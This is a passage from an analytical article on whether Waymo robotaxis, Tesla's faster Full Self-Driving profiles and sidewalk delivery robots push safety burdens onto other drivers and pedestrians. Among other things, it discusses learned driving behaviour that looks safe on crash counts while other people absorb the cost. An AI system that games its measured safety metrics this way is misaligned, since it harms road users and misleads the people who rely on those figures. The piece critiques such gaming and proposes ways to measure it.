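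The front-to-rear figure matters most for forced merges, because a driver who fails to brake for one hits the back of the merging car. The human figures count both the car that hits and the car that is hit, so human drivers would be hit from behind in about 85 of their 169 expected crashes. Individual crash reports suggest that other vehicles did nearly all the hitting in Waymo's 88 crashes. If so, Waymos almost never run into the car in front but are hit from behind about as often as human drivers.

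This estimate depends on the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo applies no correction to crashes that set off an airbag. In that group, its cars had 34 front-to-rear crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have 57 and to be the ones hit in about 28 of them. That puts Waymo's rate of being hit slightly above the human rate, though the difference could be chance.

A fleet that cut in on people far more than human drivers do would probably be hit from behind more often than this. But stopping often for passengers, braking for no good reason and forcing a way into a lane all raise the number of rear-end collisions, so we can't distinguish these causes from the total alone.

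### What the individual crash reports add

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
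| Someone ran into a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear | 4 |

Of the 48 Waymos hit from behind, 24 were at a stop sign or traffic light, six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and four had stopped for a passenger. One was in a line of stopped cars that a speeding vehicle ran into. A forced merge probably doesn't explain any of these 35 crashes, but it could explain some of the other 13, in which the Waymo was moving. One of the unclear cases also looks a little like a forced merge. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and moved into the right lane because of a dog, and another vehicle hit it from behind.

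This counts against widespread offloading, because drivers sometimes fail to brake, and a fleet that kept forcing its way into small gaps should have more such crashes. Even if all 13 crashes followed forced merges, the total number of forced merges would depend on how often one ends in a serious crash. If one in 10,000 does, there were 130,000 forced merges, or about one every 770 miles. If one in a million does, there were 13 million, or about one every eight miles. Nobody has published the real rate, so the crash reports can't be used to rule out either figure.

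*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* attributes most of the cars' own errors to excess caution, such as stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In the worst example, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in the rain. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles went round it. A fifth tried to and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it reported back pain.

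The Waymo did nothing aggressive, but other drivers still had to avoid it. Four of them succeeded, so they had no crash to report. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes the crash that did happen, because nothing touched the Waymo. The company has a fair reason for this rule, since police data don't count vehicles that nobody touched, and counting them for Waymo alone would bias the comparison. But the rule also excludes crashes that a car causes among people trying to avoid it.

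A self-driving car can place a considerable burden on other drivers without causing a crash. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that their Waymo had braked abruptly at the edge of its service area and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes while several cars swerved around it. The public knows about this incident only because the passenger posted about it.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

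Waymo has said that it changed how its cars drive partly because they were too cautious. In June 2025, SFist (2025) relayed a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that Waymos had begun to roll forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argued that assertive driving is more predictable because other people expect it. He said the company's data showed that the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

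*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described a broader change by December. Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product manager, told Bindley that the company was trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" and had needed to do so to expand in San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. One regular passenger remembered being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. She said Waymos now went round obstacles, sometimes closer to other cars than a human driver would go.

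People outside the cars gave less favourable accounts. One man told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front, which caught him off guard. In June 2026, a Los Angeles Times columnist described riding in a Waymo that nudged its way into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, drawing dirty looks from other drivers. Saxena and colleagues' simulated car learned a similar merge into a slow queue. Neither Ludwick nor Margines says whether engineers wrote the new behaviour by hand, had the software copy it from human drivers or obtained it through reinforcement learning.

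Ludwick makes a good argument about disruption. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) includes a complaint that Waymos freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. A car that waits behind a delivery van holds up everyone behind it. If it pulls out instead, it may make one oncoming driver slow down. More assertive driving could therefore reduce total disruption while shifting some of it onto drivers and pedestrians who previously weren't affected. Checking whether it has done so would require data on delay and braking, which Waymo's published safety figures don't include.

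The change has not visibly led to more injuries. In a similar comparison at 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had injury crashes with pedestrians 92 per cent less often than human drivers did, and with cyclists 82 per cent less often. The figures are now 93 and 86 per cent, and about four-fifths of the miles they cover were driven after the earlier comparison. A large rise in injuries from assertive driving would probably have shown up in these figures by now, but they don't measure how often people stop and let a Waymo go first.

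### Tesla's faster driving profiles

Tesla lets drivers choose how its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, behaves. In October 2025 the company added a profile called Mad Max. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla as saying that Mad Max offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for more information and said the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving.

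More frequent lane changes can make other drivers brake more often, even if each lane change is no riskier. If one lane change in 100 forces the driver behind to brake hard, doubling the lane changes per mile doubles the hard braking. But a profile could also change lanes more often by making better use of large gaps, and Tesla's description does not distinguish these cases.

NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports 62 complaints by December and describes cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. A legal lane change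 that makes another driver brake hard is much less likely to lead to a complaint than these clear violations.

NHTSA can act before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 it began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency's notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. But speeding is easier to establish from a short clip than the burden on a driver who brakes.

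Tesla's crash record is harder to interpret than Waymo's. In most Teslas with the system, a human driver supervises and may intervene, so a low crash count would partly reflect the vigilance of that driver and of other people. The public also sees less detail about Tesla's crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from the redacted federal records. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* finds that Tesla redacts almost all the important information about its robotaxi crashes. Nobody outside Tesla can tell from these records whether its faster profiles make other people brake more, or whether reinforcement learning had any part in those profiles.

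### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots are slow, so they seldom injure anyone badly, but they share a narrow space with people who may find it hard to move aside. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he encountered a Serve Robotics robot. By his account, reported in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), the robot kept blocking him, cut him off when he finally passed, stopped, so his scooter hit it, and then backed into him.

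Serve's account differs. In Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), the company says the robot tried to give way and then came to a full stop. Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that Serve denied the robot had reversed and said it had misread Chaney's intentions.

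On either account, stopping did not make the encounter safe. A robot that stops just in front of someone relies on that person to stop or steer around it, and a mobility scooter can't sidestep. If the robot did not reverse, a fault rule like nuPlan's would not count the collision as the robot's fault, because the scooter hit it from behind. Serve's explanation suggests a prediction error rather than a learned habit of pushing through.

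In Chicago, the complaint is more often that people move before any contact. In CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*, the resident who started a petition against the robots says that when one came towards him with its headlights on, "we instinctively got out of its way". In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, he says that people frequently have to step into the street. The same article cites a councillor in Glendale, California, who saw a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person.

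Collisions with objects are easier to document. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes two crashes within a week in March 2026, one by a Serve robot and one by a robot from its competitor Coco. Coco said the crash was its robots' first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. Both crashes broke glass and made the news because a bus shelter can't move out of the way. A pedestrian may step aside when a robot makes the same mistake, leaving no record of it.

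Robots can also block a pavement without hitting anything. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots in her way. The company blamed a deployment error that made several of them reroute at once as they left their station. Scoring each robot separately could miss much of the obstruction, as it could with the two robots that close in on a pedestrian in George and colleagues' work.

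Complaints and survey responses give conflicting evidence of how common these problems are. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge of the programme says complaints are infrequent, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* In one Chicago ward, nearly 83 per cent of about 500 survey respondents strongly disagreed with letting the robots expand, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. Both results depend on who chose to respond, since few people report a detour of two steps and people who dislike the robots have more reason to answer a survey about them.

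City rules range from limits to bans. Toronto has prohibited the robots on pavements since 2021, San Francisco confines them to less busy areas, and Chicago has banned them from two small areas. Chicago's trial ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. The city's transport department says it is assessing whether the robots can replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". This standard covers burden as well as collisions, but applying it would require measuring inconvenience, which a survey of opinion doesn't do.

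Other people may also punish someone who refuses to yield. HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass* reports that Philadelphia police arrested 78-year-old Carolyn Marvin and cited her for disorderly conduct after she refused to let a delivery robot pass. Marvin sometimes blocked robots for 10 or 15 minutes as a protest, so her case does not show what would happen to a pedestrian who merely kept walking. But if people come to believe that robots have priority, more of them will step aside and robots will have fewer collisions.

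### When children disappeared from the streets

Road safety researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades. In *One False Move* (1990), Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg asked why fewer children were dying on British roads even though traffic had grown. They compared surveys of English schoolchildren and found that the share of seven- and eight-year-olds who travelled to school without an adult had fallen from 80 per cent in 1971 to 9 per cent in 1990. They argued that the roads had not necessarily become safer, because parents had responded to the danger by keeping children away from it.

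Deaths may also have fallen because emergency medicine improved, cars and roads changed, and towns slowed traffic on some residential streets. Parents may have driven their children to school partly because more families owned cars, schools were further away, or they feared strangers. In that case, children would still have been less exposed to traffic, but not only because traffic was dangerous.

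The school figures can't show how much each explanation contributed. Dividing the fall in deaths by the fall in unaccompanied journeys would be wrong, because the deaths include children of all ages and children travelling in cars. A better measure would be deaths per road crossing by children on foot, which requires knowing how often they crossed.

Delivery robots could produce the same misleading improvement. If a wheelchair user switches streets because robots keep blocking the pavement, collisions and complaints on the original street may both fall. Even recording every encounter would miss this person, because they no longer meet the robots. A city would need to count who uses the pavement before and after the robots arrive, with a separate count for people who use wheelchairs and walking frames.

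### The missing data on braking and detours

For cars, the most useful figure would be how hard the vehicle behind brakes after a driverless car changes lanes, merges or turns in front of it. The UN lane-change limit of 3 m/s² is a convenient threshold. A company could publish the share of manoeuvres that make the vehicle behind brake harder than this, and the number of such manoeuvres per 1,000 miles. The second figure would also reflect how often the cars change lanes.

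Driverless cars should be compared with human-driven cars on the same streets at the same times. A driverless car's sensors can record human drivers changing lanes nearby, which would provide this comparison cheaply. But people may drive differently around a robotaxi, so a city could check the results with roadside cameras. Recording the gap at the start of each manoeuvre would also help, because alert drivers can make a bad merge look harmless by braking early.

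Hard braking is more common than crashes, so comparing its rates would require far less driving. If 1 per cent of human drivers' lane changes make the driver behind brake harder than 3 m/s², about 2,300 lane changes by human drivers and 2,300 by self-driving cars would usually be enough to detect a rate twice as high for the self-driving cars. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the company could probably record 2,300 of their lane changes in a day.

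A company should count braking after a cut-in separately from braking after a sudden stop, since the two need different remedies. For stopped cars, it could report how many vehicles had to go around them or wait, and for how long. At crosswalks, it could report how often a pedestrian who arrived first also crossed first. Comparing these figures across software releases on the same streets would show whether more assertive driving shifts effort onto other people. To link a change to reinforcement learning, the company would also have to disclose how it trained each release.

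If vehicles brake hard no more often behind Waymos than behind human drivers, other drivers' extra effort does not explain Waymo's low crash count. If they brake hard much more often behind Waymos, Waymo's reduction in injuries is still real, but it is partly due to other drivers.

A city could ask delivery-robot companies to count how often people stop, change course or step off the kerb near a robot, with separate figures for people with mobility aids. The same counts on pavements without robots would provide a baseline. Next City reports that delivery-robot companies have been more willing than companies such as Waymo to share data with cities, although cities are still working out what to require. Chicago could make these counts a condition of letting the robots stay after May 2027.
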